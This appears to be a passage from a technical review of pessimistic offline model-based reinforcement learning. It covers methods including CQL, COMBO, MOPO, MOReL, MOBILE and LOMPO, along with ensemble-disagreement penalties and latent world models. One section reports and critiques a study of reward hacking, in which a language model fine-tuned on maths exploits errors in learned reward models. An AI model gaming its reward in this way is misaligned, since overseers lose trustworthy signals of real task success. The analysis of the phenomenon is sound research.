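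When the policy changes during training, as it does in the practical algorithm, it must also change slowly for the bound to hold. Kumar and colleagues extend the theory to linear critics and some neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

Without the upward push, CQL would give a lower bound on the value of every action at the dataset's states, but the estimates would be much lower. On three Hopper datasets, this stricter version underestimated the policy's value by 23 to 157, compared with 7 to 43 for the main version. Dropping the upward push also cut the return on the medium dataset from 1,866 to 1,028, but barely changed it on medium-expert, from 3,628 to 3,610.

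### Penalties on imagined states

CQL lowers values only at recorded states. Kumar and colleagues justify this on the grounds that ordinary offline training evaluates unseen actions but never unseen states. That reasoning doesn't apply when an agent has a world model, because the critic has to evaluate the imagined states where rollouts end.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, therefore apply the downward push to pairs of states and actions from the model's rollouts, and the upward push to recorded pairs. The critic also learns from both kinds of data. If it can set every value separately, each update subtracts

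$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{f\,d(s,a)+(1-f)\,\rho(s,a)}$$

from the target. Here $\rho$ is how often a pair occurs in the rollouts, $d$ how often it occurs in the dataset, $f$ the share of recorded data in training and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. (This form assumes that the same policy generates the rollouts for the penalty and for training.)

When half the training data is recorded and half is imagined, each update lowers the value of a state-action pair that occurs only in rollouts by $2\beta$ and raises the value of one that occurs only in the dataset by $2\beta$. Unlike CQL's penalty on C, this penalty has a limit, because the world model supplies a target for the imagined pair. If that target is too high by more than the penalty, the learned value can still be an overestimate.

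Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\beta$, COMBO underestimates the policy's value on average over the states in which episodes start. It may overestimate values at other states in the dataset, so its bound covers fewer states than CQL's, but its critic is less pessimistic.

Yu and colleagues tested whether it matters where the penalty is applied by comparing COMBO with a critic that trained on rollouts but had CQL's penalty at recorded states. In all three tasks, the agent had to learn a behavior that the data collectors had not been attempting. A simulated cheetah had to jump using data from running, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, and a robot arm had to close a door using data from opening it.

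| Task | COMBO | Rollouts with CQL's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jumping (return) | 5,393 | 4,053 |
| Running at an angle (return) | 2,765 | 809 |
| Closing the door (success) | 100% | 62.7% |

COMBO also worked in a latent space learned from images. Its average score on four walking datasets was 66.1, compared with 45.5 for a latent version of MBPO, which has no pessimism. On two door-opening datasets, COMBO succeeded in 100 and 96.7 per cent of trials, while latent MBPO never succeeded.

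COMBO never reached the goal in the medium and large AntMaze tasks, according to results that *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2024) collects from the original papers. CQL, which has no world model, succeeded in 15 to 61 per cent of trials on the same tasks. Lowering values in the right places is therefore not enough if the rollouts are poor training data.

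### The lowest of many critics

An agent can also use the lowest estimate of several critics, as RAVL does. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested this with SAC-N, a version of soft actor-critic with $N$ critics instead of two. If the critics' estimates for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest one averages

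$$m - m_N\,\sigma,$$

where $m_N$ is the factor that inflated the best of $N$ scores in the optimizer's curse, here working in the opposite direction. Going from ten critics to 500 only doubles it, from 1.54 to 3.04.

An and colleagues found that SAC-N with ten critics penalised random actions much more than recorded ones. Unlike CQL, SAC-N can leave an unseen action almost unpenalised if all critics give it a similar value, and its policies chose actions farther from the data than CQL's did.

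Averaged over 18 D4RL datasets, ordinary soft actor-critic scored 16.2, CQL 73.7 and SAC-N 84.5. But SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on Hopper, which helps explain why Kumar and colleagues had found taking the minimum of an ensemble so ineffective. They used at most 20 critics, and the minimum still overestimated values by 885,000 on Hopper medium.

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to their slopes. Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 10, and both estimates rise by 3 for a small change in the action. They then agree on 13 for the new action, and taking the minimum does nothing. If one estimate rises by 3 and the other falls by 3, the minimum is 7. More generally, the variance of the critics' estimates at a distance $k$ from a recorded action, in direction $w$, is roughly

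$$k^2\,w^\top\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_a Q_j)\,w,$$

so critics with similar slopes agree on nearby unseen actions whether or not they are right.

Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC) adds a training term that penalises critics for having similar slopes. It averaged 85.2, slightly more than SAC-N, and used fewer than 50 critics on Hopper. The term helped more when data were scarce. On a dataset of only 5,000 steps of people demonstrating how to turn a pen with a robotic hand, EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

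### Lower expectiles of imagined returns

Park and Lee's method, Lower Expectile Q-learning (LEQ), is pessimistic about differences between rollouts and does not need an ensemble of critics. For a set of imagined returns $x$, it looks for the estimate $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(q-x)^2\big], \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1-\tau & \text{if } q > x,\\ \tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This estimate is called the $\tau$-expectile. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the average. At lower values of $\tau$, the loss penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, which lowers the estimate. For example, if four rollouts give returns of 10, 10, 10 and 2, their average is 8 but their 0.1-expectile is 4.

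LEQ uses ten-step rollouts from an ensemble of world models. Its targets are $\lambda$-returns, which blend estimates that use predicted rewards for different numbers of steps and then the critic's value. The policy also learns from the lower expectile. Recorded steps keep their ordinary targets.

Across eight AntMaze datasets, LEQ succeeded in 57.7 per cent of trials on average. Replacing the expectile with the uncertainty penalty from MOBILE lowered this to 42.4 per cent. With one-step targets instead of $\lambda$-returns, the expectile's advantage was smaller, at 46.7 per cent against 42.4 per cent for the penalty. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points on one maze.

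Another experiment suggests that the balance of real and imagined data mattered at least as much as the form of pessimism. Park and Lee gave MOBILE some of LEQ's technical features, but it still succeeded in only 1.8 per cent of trials. Cutting the weight of imagined data in the critic's loss from 95 to 25 per cent raised its success rate to 26.6 per cent.

LEQ cannot detect an error that all its rollouts share, because the lower expectile of several equally optimistic returns is just as optimistic. In the medium mazes, for example, some places lie close together on opposite sides of a wall, and every world model in the ensemble predicted that the agent could pass through the wall. LEQ's scores on the walking and hopping tasks also sometimes dropped suddenly to zero, mainly because the models failed to predict falls.

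### How much pessimism to use

In CQL, $\alpha$ is often between 1 and 10. Kumar and colleagues mostly used an adaptive version that raises $\alpha$ whenever the difference between the two terms in the penalty exceeds a threshold. On one medium AntMaze dataset, this version succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a fixed $\alpha$ of 5, but the threshold needs tuning. In some runs, a threshold of 2 drove $\alpha$ into the millions and values down to about −1 million. On some datasets of human demonstrations, a threshold of 10 let values rise above 1 million, while a threshold of 5 worked.

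Kumar and colleagues could spot these failures without running the policy, because the predicted values were plainly impossible. Choosing between two plausible settings is harder. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests CQL's penalty at several strengths on Cube Double, a manipulation task. The strength that kept the policy closest to the recorded behaviour did not give the highest success rate. The proposed explanation is that a strong penalty also lowers the values of good actions and shrinks the differences between them, as happened to A's lead over B.

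COMBO's results depended heavily on the strength of its penalty, $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 5 increased the score on Walker2d medium from 1.9 to 81.9, but lowered it on HalfCheetah medium-replay from 55.1 to 9.3. Yu and colleagues therefore propose choosing $\beta$ offline, by taking the setting with the lowest average value on imagined pairs relative to recorded ones. When they compared these two strengths on nine datasets, this rule led to the better choice every time. A lower relative value need not always mean a better policy, though, because a much stronger penalty could also lower it while suppressing good actions.

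More training can make CQL's pessimism worse. According to *RankQ* (2026), the values of unseen actions can keep falling until the critic's estimates drop extremely steeply between recorded and unseen actions. Calibrated Q-learning, a later variant, prevents this by setting a lower limit on the values, but it still favours recorded actions regardless of their quality. *RankQ* instead trains the critic to rank successful actions above worse variants. Ni and colleagues' Bayesian agent NEUBAY avoids deliberate pessimism.

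### Pessimism and drifted latents

The conservative methods above all train a policy, and the bounds for CQL and COMBO concern that policy's average value. None of these methods was built for a planner that searches at decision time. Such a planner can try many action sequences that the policy would rarely choose, and its rollouts can end in latent states unlike any the critic was trained on.

CQL's penalty does not apply to imagined latents that are absent from the training data. If Singh had added the penalty to the learned cost in TwoRoom and trained the cost only on encoded latents, it would not have directly corrected the estimates for imagined ones. Any protection against errors in those estimates would have depended on how the network generalised.

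COMBO and LEQ train on imagined states, but mainly on those their rollout policies reach. The results of *VPFlow* suggest that this may not be enough for an unrestricted search.

Taking the minimum value over an ensemble of critics requires no training on the latent being scored, but it helps only if the critics disagree about that latent. Critics that share an encoder and a world model receive the same drifted latent, so its error may affect them all. For example, if the latent wrongly places the agent on the far side of a wall, every critic can value that position correctly, and taking the minimum will not lower the plan's score.

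Tests with images give mixed support for pessimism in latent spaces. COMBO clearly improved on latent MBPO. LEQ, combined with DreamerV3, averaged 38.5 on the eight datasets of V-D4RL, compared with 30.2 for imitating the data and 40.2 for the best method without a world model. These scores measure how well the policies performed, not whether the critics gave low values to the latents a planner would select.

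### Pessimism's Paradox

Conservative offline training might also cause trouble if the agent later learns online. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report such an effect in language models in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using direct preference optimisation. They set the coefficient $\beta$, which controls how close the trained model must stay to the original, to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38.

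Each version then continued training on school-level maths problems. Its reward was the average score from three smaller models trained to predict human preferences. Sahoo and colleagues separately measured how many answers were correct. They divided the learned reward and the accuracy by their respective starting sizes, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and summed the positive differences over training. This measure of reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a learned reward, was 31.1 for the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

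The evidence that offline conservatism caused the increase is weak. With three settings, the results would rise in this order by chance one time in six. The formula for the penalty during online training also includes $\beta$, so the highest $\beta$ strengthened that penalty too, and the experiment did not vary offline conservatism alone. For most of training, the difference between learned reward and accuracy was negative, which is the opposite of what reward hacking would produce, and the measure ignores these periods. For the lowest $\beta$, the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests that dividing by a starting value near zero distorted the results.

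The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a higher $\beta$ makes the model's answers less varied and so easier to push toward answers that the reward models score wrongly. Yet the randomness of the model's word choices was nearly the same at all three settings, and their proof implies that this randomness should increase with $\beta$. Answers from the most conservative version were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The reward models did disagree more about those answers, with an average spread of 2.09 versus 1.80 for the least conservative version.

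Little of this transfers directly to planning with a world model. The experiment had no world model, no critic trained by bootstrapping and no search over imagined futures. Its conservatism also restricted the policy and left the reward models unchanged, whereas CQL and the other methods in this section lower the estimates that the policy learns from. A closer parallel would be an agent that first imitates its dataset closely and then plans with an ordinary critic. The initial imitation would not correct the critic's errors, and the planner could still find them.

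## Penalties for disagreement within an ensemble

Conservative methods such as CQL lower the critic's values, while MOPO and similar methods lower the imagined rewards wherever the world model's predictions are uncertain. They usually estimate this uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics networks trained on the same data.

### Why the networks disagree

For their offline method *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training batches. Training pulls all four predictions for a recorded step towards the same recorded outcome. An unfamiliar step has no recorded outcome, so each network extrapolates in its own way.

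*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple measure of disagreement. If $f_1,\dots,f_M$ are the networks' predictions and $\mu$ is their average, then

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\|^2.$$

Suppose five networks each predict a robot's position after an action. For a familiar action they predict 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1, and for an unfamiliar one they predict 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 5 both times, but the disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.004 for the familiar action and 8 for the unfamiliar one.

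### MOPO's guarantee

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned this idea into a lower bound on the real return. They start by asking what a single wrong prediction costs. Let $T$ be the real dynamics, $\hat T$ the learned dynamics and $V^\pi$ the real value of policy $\pi$. If the agent takes one step in the model and then continues in reality, the model overstates the value of what follows by

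$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\,V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\,V^\pi(s').$$

Now imagine an agent that spends its first $j$ steps in the model and the rest in reality. Raising $j$ by one replaces one real step with an imagined one. Adding up all these replacements gives the whole difference between the return in the model, $\hat\eta$, and the real return, $\eta$:

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

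where the average runs over imagined states and actions. Subtracting at least $\gamma G$ from every imagined reward would therefore remove any overestimate. Nobody knows $G$, because it depends on the real value function. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, $G$ is at most the model's misplaced probability divided by $1-\gamma$. MOPO assumes that some estimate $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the misplaced probability for every state and action, and trains the policy on

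$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Under this assumption, every policy's real return is at least as high as its return in the penalised model. The chosen policy's real return is at least $\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for every alternative $\pi$, where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the imagined rollouts of $\pi$. For example, if some policy has a real return of 80 and its penalties add up to 5, the chosen policy's real return is at least 70.

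The guarantee requires a large penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99, so if the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, the agent's penalty is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the largest possible reward.

In practice, MOPO replaces $u$ with a rough estimate and treats $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state, and the estimate is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also doesn't measure disagreement directly, since it is large even when five networks predict the same wide bell curve.

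### A false shortcut

The two-room task shows what the penalty does and how much its effect depends on $\lambda$. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps, there is no discounting, and the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. The agent can try to walk through the wall, which works in the learned model but not in reality. It can also use a door that rarely appears in the data, take the usual, longer route, or stand still. The table gives each option's score in the penalised model.

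| Option | Real return | Sum of $u$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=25$ | $\lambda=250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the wall | −100 | 5.0 | **−1** | −51 | −126 | −1,251 |
| Little-used door | −20 | 1.5 | −20 | **−35** | −57.5 | −395 |
| Usual door | −40 | 0.4 | −40 | −44 | **−50** | −140 |
| Standing still | −100 | 0.1 | −100 | −101 | −102.5 | **−125** |

Without a penalty, the agent walks into the wall. With any $\lambda$ between about 5.4 and 18.2, it takes the best real route. Above 18.2 it takes the usual door, and above 200 it stands still, which is as bad as walking into the wall. These limits can't be determined from the scores in the model.

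Ni and colleagues found the same problem in a task with two levers, where the data covered only one. That lever gave a reward half the time. Their networks' predictions agreed closely for this lever, and their disagreement about the other was about ten times as large. With a large enough $\lambda$, the agent always pulled the familiar lever, even when the other gave more reward. Another agent had no penalty and was trained to adapt to whichever of the networks' predictions turned out to be true. It briefly tried the unfamiliar lever and then settled on the better one. When the familiar lever was better, this agent got slightly less reward than it would have by never trying the other.

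### Ending the rollout instead

MOReL measures disagreement as the largest difference between any two of its four predictions. If this exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout moves to a state called HALT. The agent can't leave HALT and receives a negative reward, $-\kappa$, at every further step.

In the two-room example, suppose crossing the wall produces a disagreement of 5 in a single step and passing through the little-used doorway produces 1.2. A threshold of 2 blocks only the wall, while a threshold of 1 also blocks the doorway. MOPO's agent may still accept a large penalty if the imagined reward behind it is larger, but with a large $\kappa$, MOReL's agent avoids HALT however much imagined reward lies beyond it. Yu and colleagues consider the gradual penalty an advantage because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground.

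Kidambi and colleagues prove that the return in the pessimistic model exceeds the real return by only a small amount, provided the model is accurate wherever the switch stays off. The price depends on when the best policy would first enter unknown territory. If $T$ is that step, rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and HALT costs $R_{\max}$ per step, pessimism adds at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

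to the agent's loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^T$ is 0.90 if the best policy enters unknown territory after 10 steps, and 0.05 if it does so after 300.

In the MOReL experiments, planning in the learned model without a safeguard worked about as well as some earlier model-free methods. But on three of four simulated robots, its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred policy updates. MOReL improved almost steadily, and its return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its return in the real environment.

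MOReL averaged 64.4 on 12 D4RL datasets, against 36.6 for MOPO. But this isn't good evidence for the switch. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MOReL's score comes from a later release of D4RL with better-performing data.

### What the penalty contributes

MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the same kind of agent without a penalty, on 11 of those 12 datasets. Its average score was 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0.

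Yu and colleagues also compared several penalties within MOPO on four tasks. Two use ordinary medium-replay data. The other two, cheetah jumping and running at an angle, are the tasks in COMBO's tests that require new behaviour. The table gives average returns and their spread between runs.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | Cheetah jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
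| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Largest learned standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |

The penalty made no difference to the average on HalfCheetah medium-replay, but it was essential for the two new behaviours. The unpenalised result for jumping was unstable, and MBPO reached 2,971 on the same task. With the penalty, the four-legged robot could learn to run at 45 degrees from data of running straight ahead, but not at 60 or 90 degrees.

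The last row uses the simulator to measure each prediction's error, which an offline agent can't do. Yu and colleagues present it as an upper limit on their approach, but on the jumping task it did slightly worse than the learned standard deviation, possibly because error in the predicted state is a poor measure of the resulting error in value.

### Tracking the errors of an exploiting policy

A penalty can remove exploitation only if it is high where the policy finds errors. Lu and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they trained ensembles on one D4RL dataset and measured prediction errors on other datasets from the same robot. The second test was much closer to what a planner does. They trained policies in the model for 500 rounds without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then reset the simulator to each state these policies had visited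 in the model, took the same action and compared the outcomes.

The table gives rank correlations between each penalty and the true error.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
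| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Exploitation considerably weakened the three better penalties on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper. A penalty that works on held-out recordings may therefore be less reliable on the steps that a policy has learned to exploit, depending on the robot.

Lu and colleagues also found that errors tend to come in short spikes from which a rollout can recover. The penalties were good at detecting these spikes. In 90 per cent of random pairings, a step from the worst 10 per cent by prediction error had a higher ensemble standard deviation than an ordinary step. When they defined the worst steps by distance from the dataset instead, the figure fell to 79 per cent. Some steps far from the data are easy to predict, so an ensemble penalty can leave the agent more freedom than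 a rule that keeps it near recorded actions.

MOPO's original search tried only 1 and 5 for both $\lambda$ and the rollout length. Lu and colleagues searched more widely over these settings, the type of penalty and the number of networks, separately for each dataset. This tuning raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2. On Hopper medium, the score rose from 17.3 to 69.3, with a $\lambda$ of 37 and rollouts of 42 steps.

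Many of the best settings combined large penalties with long rollouts. Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to more data from the current policy. Longer rollouts also give less weight to the value of the final state, which is untrained, so better control of model error may not fully explain the gain. Like much tuning on D4RL, the search relied on trial runs in the simulator. A single configuration that adjusted $\lambda$ automatically averaged 49.0 across all 12 datasets.

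### Right order, wrong size

A penalty must also be the right size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) found that in one released system, RWM-U, disagreement ranks prediction errors well but greatly understates their size. RWM-U learns a world model of a four-legged robot and penalises disagreement among five networks. Singh compared its predictions with recorded movements. At 100 steps, the length of the method's rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6 per cent of the errors were smaller than the ensemble's standard deviation, compared with the 68 per cent expected if the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, 4.6 per cent would mean that the errors were about 17 times as large as the disagreement implied.

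Singh attributes part of the problem to averaging during the rollouts. After each step, the system averages the five predictions and gives the result to every network as its next input. The networks therefore start each step from the same state, however wrong it is, so their disagreement does not accumulate the way the error does. Letting each network continue from its own prediction raised the share from 4.6 to 33 per cent. Even after a single step, the error was larger than the disagreement implied.

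A larger $\lambda$ can correct a penalty that is too small by a constant factor, but not one whose shortfall grows along the rollout, because a weight that suits the first step is too low for the hundredth. Singh fitted a separate rescaling for each rollout length on recorded episodes, which brought the share back to about 68 per cent but still left too many very large errors.

The learned standard deviations in this system are even less useful. During training, each network predicts a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, draws a sample from that bell curve and pays the squared distance between the sample and the true outcome $y$. The average cost is

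$$(m-y)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is always lowest at $\sigma = 0$, however noisy the outcomes are. RWM-U doesn't use these values in its penalty, and MOPO trains its networks by maximum likelihood, which avoids this flaw.

Singh tested one robot with one way of walking and trained no policy, so the effect of the miscalibration on behaviour is unknown. The recorded movements were also not optimised against the ensemble, unlike the exploiting policies of Lu and colleagues.

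*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that good calibration on average does not guarantee calibration in rare, safety-critical cases, and recommends tracking disagreement at each rollout depth. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that, in a family of latent world models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 on data from the task's policy but only 0.027 on data from random behaviour. *Biased Dreams* also reports that disagreement no longer reflects accumulated error in long latent rollouts.

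### What disagreement misses

All the networks can make the same mistake. They share a dataset and usually an architecture, so they may extrapolate in the same direction. If every network in the two-room example predicted that the agent could pass through the wall, the sum of $u$ for that option might be 0.02 instead of 5. Its score would then be $-1 - 0.02\lambda$, and no value of $\lambda$ would give any other option a higher score. Park and Lee found an ensemble with this fault in AntMaze. The fault is more likely when the networks share some of their layers. RWM-U's five networks share most of theirs, and Singh points out that they can disagree only about information those layers pass on.

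Some penalties also confuse noise with ignorance. The ensemble's total variance, whose square root did best in Lu and colleagues' tests, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i-\mu^*)^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation that network $i$ predicts and $\mu^*$ is the average of the means. On a slippery floor, all networks might correctly predict a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, for a total variance of 1. On an unfamiliar floor, each might predict almost no noise while their means have a variance of 1, and the total would be nearly the same. More data would shrink only the variance on the unfamiliar floor, yet the penalty treats both floors alike. The D4RL robots move without random noise, so the benchmark gives this confusion little chance to do harm.

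Using only the differences between the means avoids the confusion, but *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) cautions that this measure's accuracy depends on how well the ensemble has learned.

Disagreement about the dynamics also does not directly measure error in the critic. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) identifies the critic as a second source of extrapolation error. If all networks correctly predict that a plan ends in an unfamiliar state, the penalty is zero however much the critic overestimates that state's value, as in Sims and colleagues' experiment with true dynamics.

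### Disagreement about values

A penalty on disagreement between predicted states also ignores how much that disagreement matters for reaching the goal. Suppose half the networks place the agent 0.1 units to the left of some point and half place it 0.1 units to the right. On an open floor, the two positions are almost equally far from the goal, but if the dividing wall runs between them, one may be 1 step away and the other 40.

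MOBILE, introduced in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), therefore measures disagreement in the critic's training targets. It computes the target $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$ for next states predicted by different networks and penalises the spread of the targets. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the two positions at the wall give targets of −2 and −41, with a standard deviation of 19.5. On the open floor, where the goal might be 30 or 30.2 steps away, the standard deviation is 0.1.

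This makes the penalty sensitive to value, but the penalty still relies on the critic. In the unfamiliar corner, the critic always gives the same predicted state the same wrong value, so the targets agree. An ensemble of critics, such as RAVL's, is more likely to expose this error.

In *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) measured how often such penalties are at least as large as the error in the target. The theory requires this to hold everywhere. They used states and actions from ten test episodes per policy. The table includes their own method, MOMBO, along with MOPO and MOBILE.

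| Hopper dataset | MOPO covers the error | MOBILE covers the error | MOMBO covers the error | MOBILE's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 14% | 85% | 61% | 31.3 |
| medium | 4% | 41% | 55% | 103.6 |
| medium-replay | 2% | 3% | 17% | 105.1 |
| medium-expert | 4% | 43% | 51% | 112.5 |

On medium-replay, MOBILE's penalty was at least as large as the error only 3 per cent of the time, yet the policy scored better than the reference expert. The formal guarantee therefore cannot explain this success. A penalty that is too small can still rank plans correctly, or, as Sims and colleagues argue, it may help by lowering the values of untrained endpoints.

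MOMBO changes how the penalty is computed. MOBILE draws ten random next states and passes each through the critic, which makes the estimated spread noisy. MOMBO instead passes a mean and a variance through the critic, layer by layer. For a unit that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. MOMBO treats this output as a new bell curve and repeats the calculation at the next layer. With $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ as the final mean and standard deviation, the target is

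$$r + \gamma\,\mu_Q - \beta\,\gamma\,\sigma_Q,$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism. Over 12 D4RL datasets MOMBO's final average was 79.5, against 79.8 for MOBILE and 67.6 for MOPO. It learned faster, with an average score during training of 70.5, compared with 67.7 for MOBILE. The calculation ignores correlations between units and treats the critic itself as exact.

MOBILE and MOMBO consider uncertainty about one step at a time. Uncertainty about later steps matters too, and Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, showed how to add it up. They consider all the models that fit the data and ask how much a policy's value varies between them. This variance, $U(s)$, obeys a relation much like the one for values:

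$$U(s) = \gamma^2 w(s) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U(s')\big].$$

The average is over next states under the policy and the average model. The local term $w(s)$ is the total variance in the next state's value minus the part that comes from noise. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and the next state is worth either 10 or 0. If one model is certain of the state worth 10 and the other is certain of the state worth 0, the total variance is 25, none of it comes from noise, and $w$ is 25. If both models give each state a probability of one half, the total variance is still 25, but all of it comes from noise, so $w$ is 0.

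In a small example, an earlier formula gave a variance of 21.3, where the correct value was 15.7. The correct formula assumes that an episode never visits a state twice and that errors in different states are independent. The second assumption is unrealistic for a neural network that generalises between states. Luis and colleagues used $U$ to reward exploration. A cautious planner could instead subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{U}$, but a mistake shared by all the plausible models would not increase this penalty.

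*VIPO* addresses the problem earlier, during training of the world model. It describes heuristic uncertainty estimates as potentially unreliable and uses inconsistencies in value estimates as an additional training signal.

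## Latent rollouts that track their own uncertainty

Most of the penalties in the previous section are for models that predict a robot's positions and speeds, where a disagreement of 10 centimetres is easy to interpret. A latent has no physical units, and the encoder that produces it can be wrong before the world model predicts anything.

### Why latents make uncertainty harder to measure

Stretching a latent coordinate tenfold, as in the earlier example with two goals, doesn't change how accurate the predictions are, but it multiplies the variance between two networks' predictions for that coordinate by 100. A penalty weight that suits one trained encoder may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

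Latent predictions from networks with separate encoders cannot be compared. One network might represent the left room as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), so they would disagree at every step even if both were exact. The members of an ensemble must therefore predict in one shared latent space, which means they also share the encoder's mistakes.

Those mistakes can be large. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes how an encoder can merge different situations. Given an image of an unfamiliar maze, the encoder may place the agent and the goal correctly but replace the walls with those of a maze from the training data. Every network in an ensemble would then start from the same wrong walls, and all could agree on a route that is actually blocked. The squared pixel error of the paper's model when reconstructing images was roughly 100 times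 as large on ten tasks left out of training as on ten familiar ones.

A world model can also jump back to familiar latents after an unfamiliar step. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car, none of which showed it entering a forbidden region. When the car drove into that region in the model's rollout, it then appeared in a safe place elsewhere. The latent after the jump is ordinary, so a test of that latent alone doesn't detect the error. A useful test has to use the latent before the step together with the action.

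### LOMPO

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) adapts MOPO's penalty to latents. Its method, LOMPO, has one image encoder and an ensemble of $K$ networks that predict the next latent. Each training step picks one network at random and trains it to match the latent that the encoder infers from the next recorded image. All the networks therefore learn to predict in the same space, and training takes about as much computation as it would for a single model.

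Part of the latent is a running memory of earlier steps, and a single network computes it for the whole ensemble. The predictions of the $K$ networks can therefore differ only in the other part.

In an imagined rollout, LOMPO draws the next latent $z'$ from one randomly chosen network $\hat T_k$. It averages the rewards predicted for the different networks' latents and subtracts

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log \hat T_k(z'\mid z,a)\big].$$

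This measure avoids the problem of units, because rescaling the latents shifts every log-likelihood by the same constant and leaves the variance unchanged. But it can miss real disagreement. Suppose two networks predict bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2. If the sampled latent is 0, the log-likelihoods differ by 2 and their variance is 1. If the sampled latent is 1, the log-likelihoods are equal and the penalty disappears. When Lu and colleagues compared four measures in tests that used positions and speeds, this one tracked prediction errors worst.

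MOPO's lower bound on the real return carries over to LOMPO if the latent contains everything that affects the future and the penalty is large enough to cover the model's error. An encoder that maps two different mazes to the same latent breaks the first condition. LOMPO's penalty, the variance of log-likelihoods, is not guaranteed to meet the second.

LOMPO trains its actor and critic only on latents. Half of each batch is encoded from recorded images and half comes from imagined rollouts, so the critic learns from both kinds, unlike the critic that Sommer and Schilling gave their planner.

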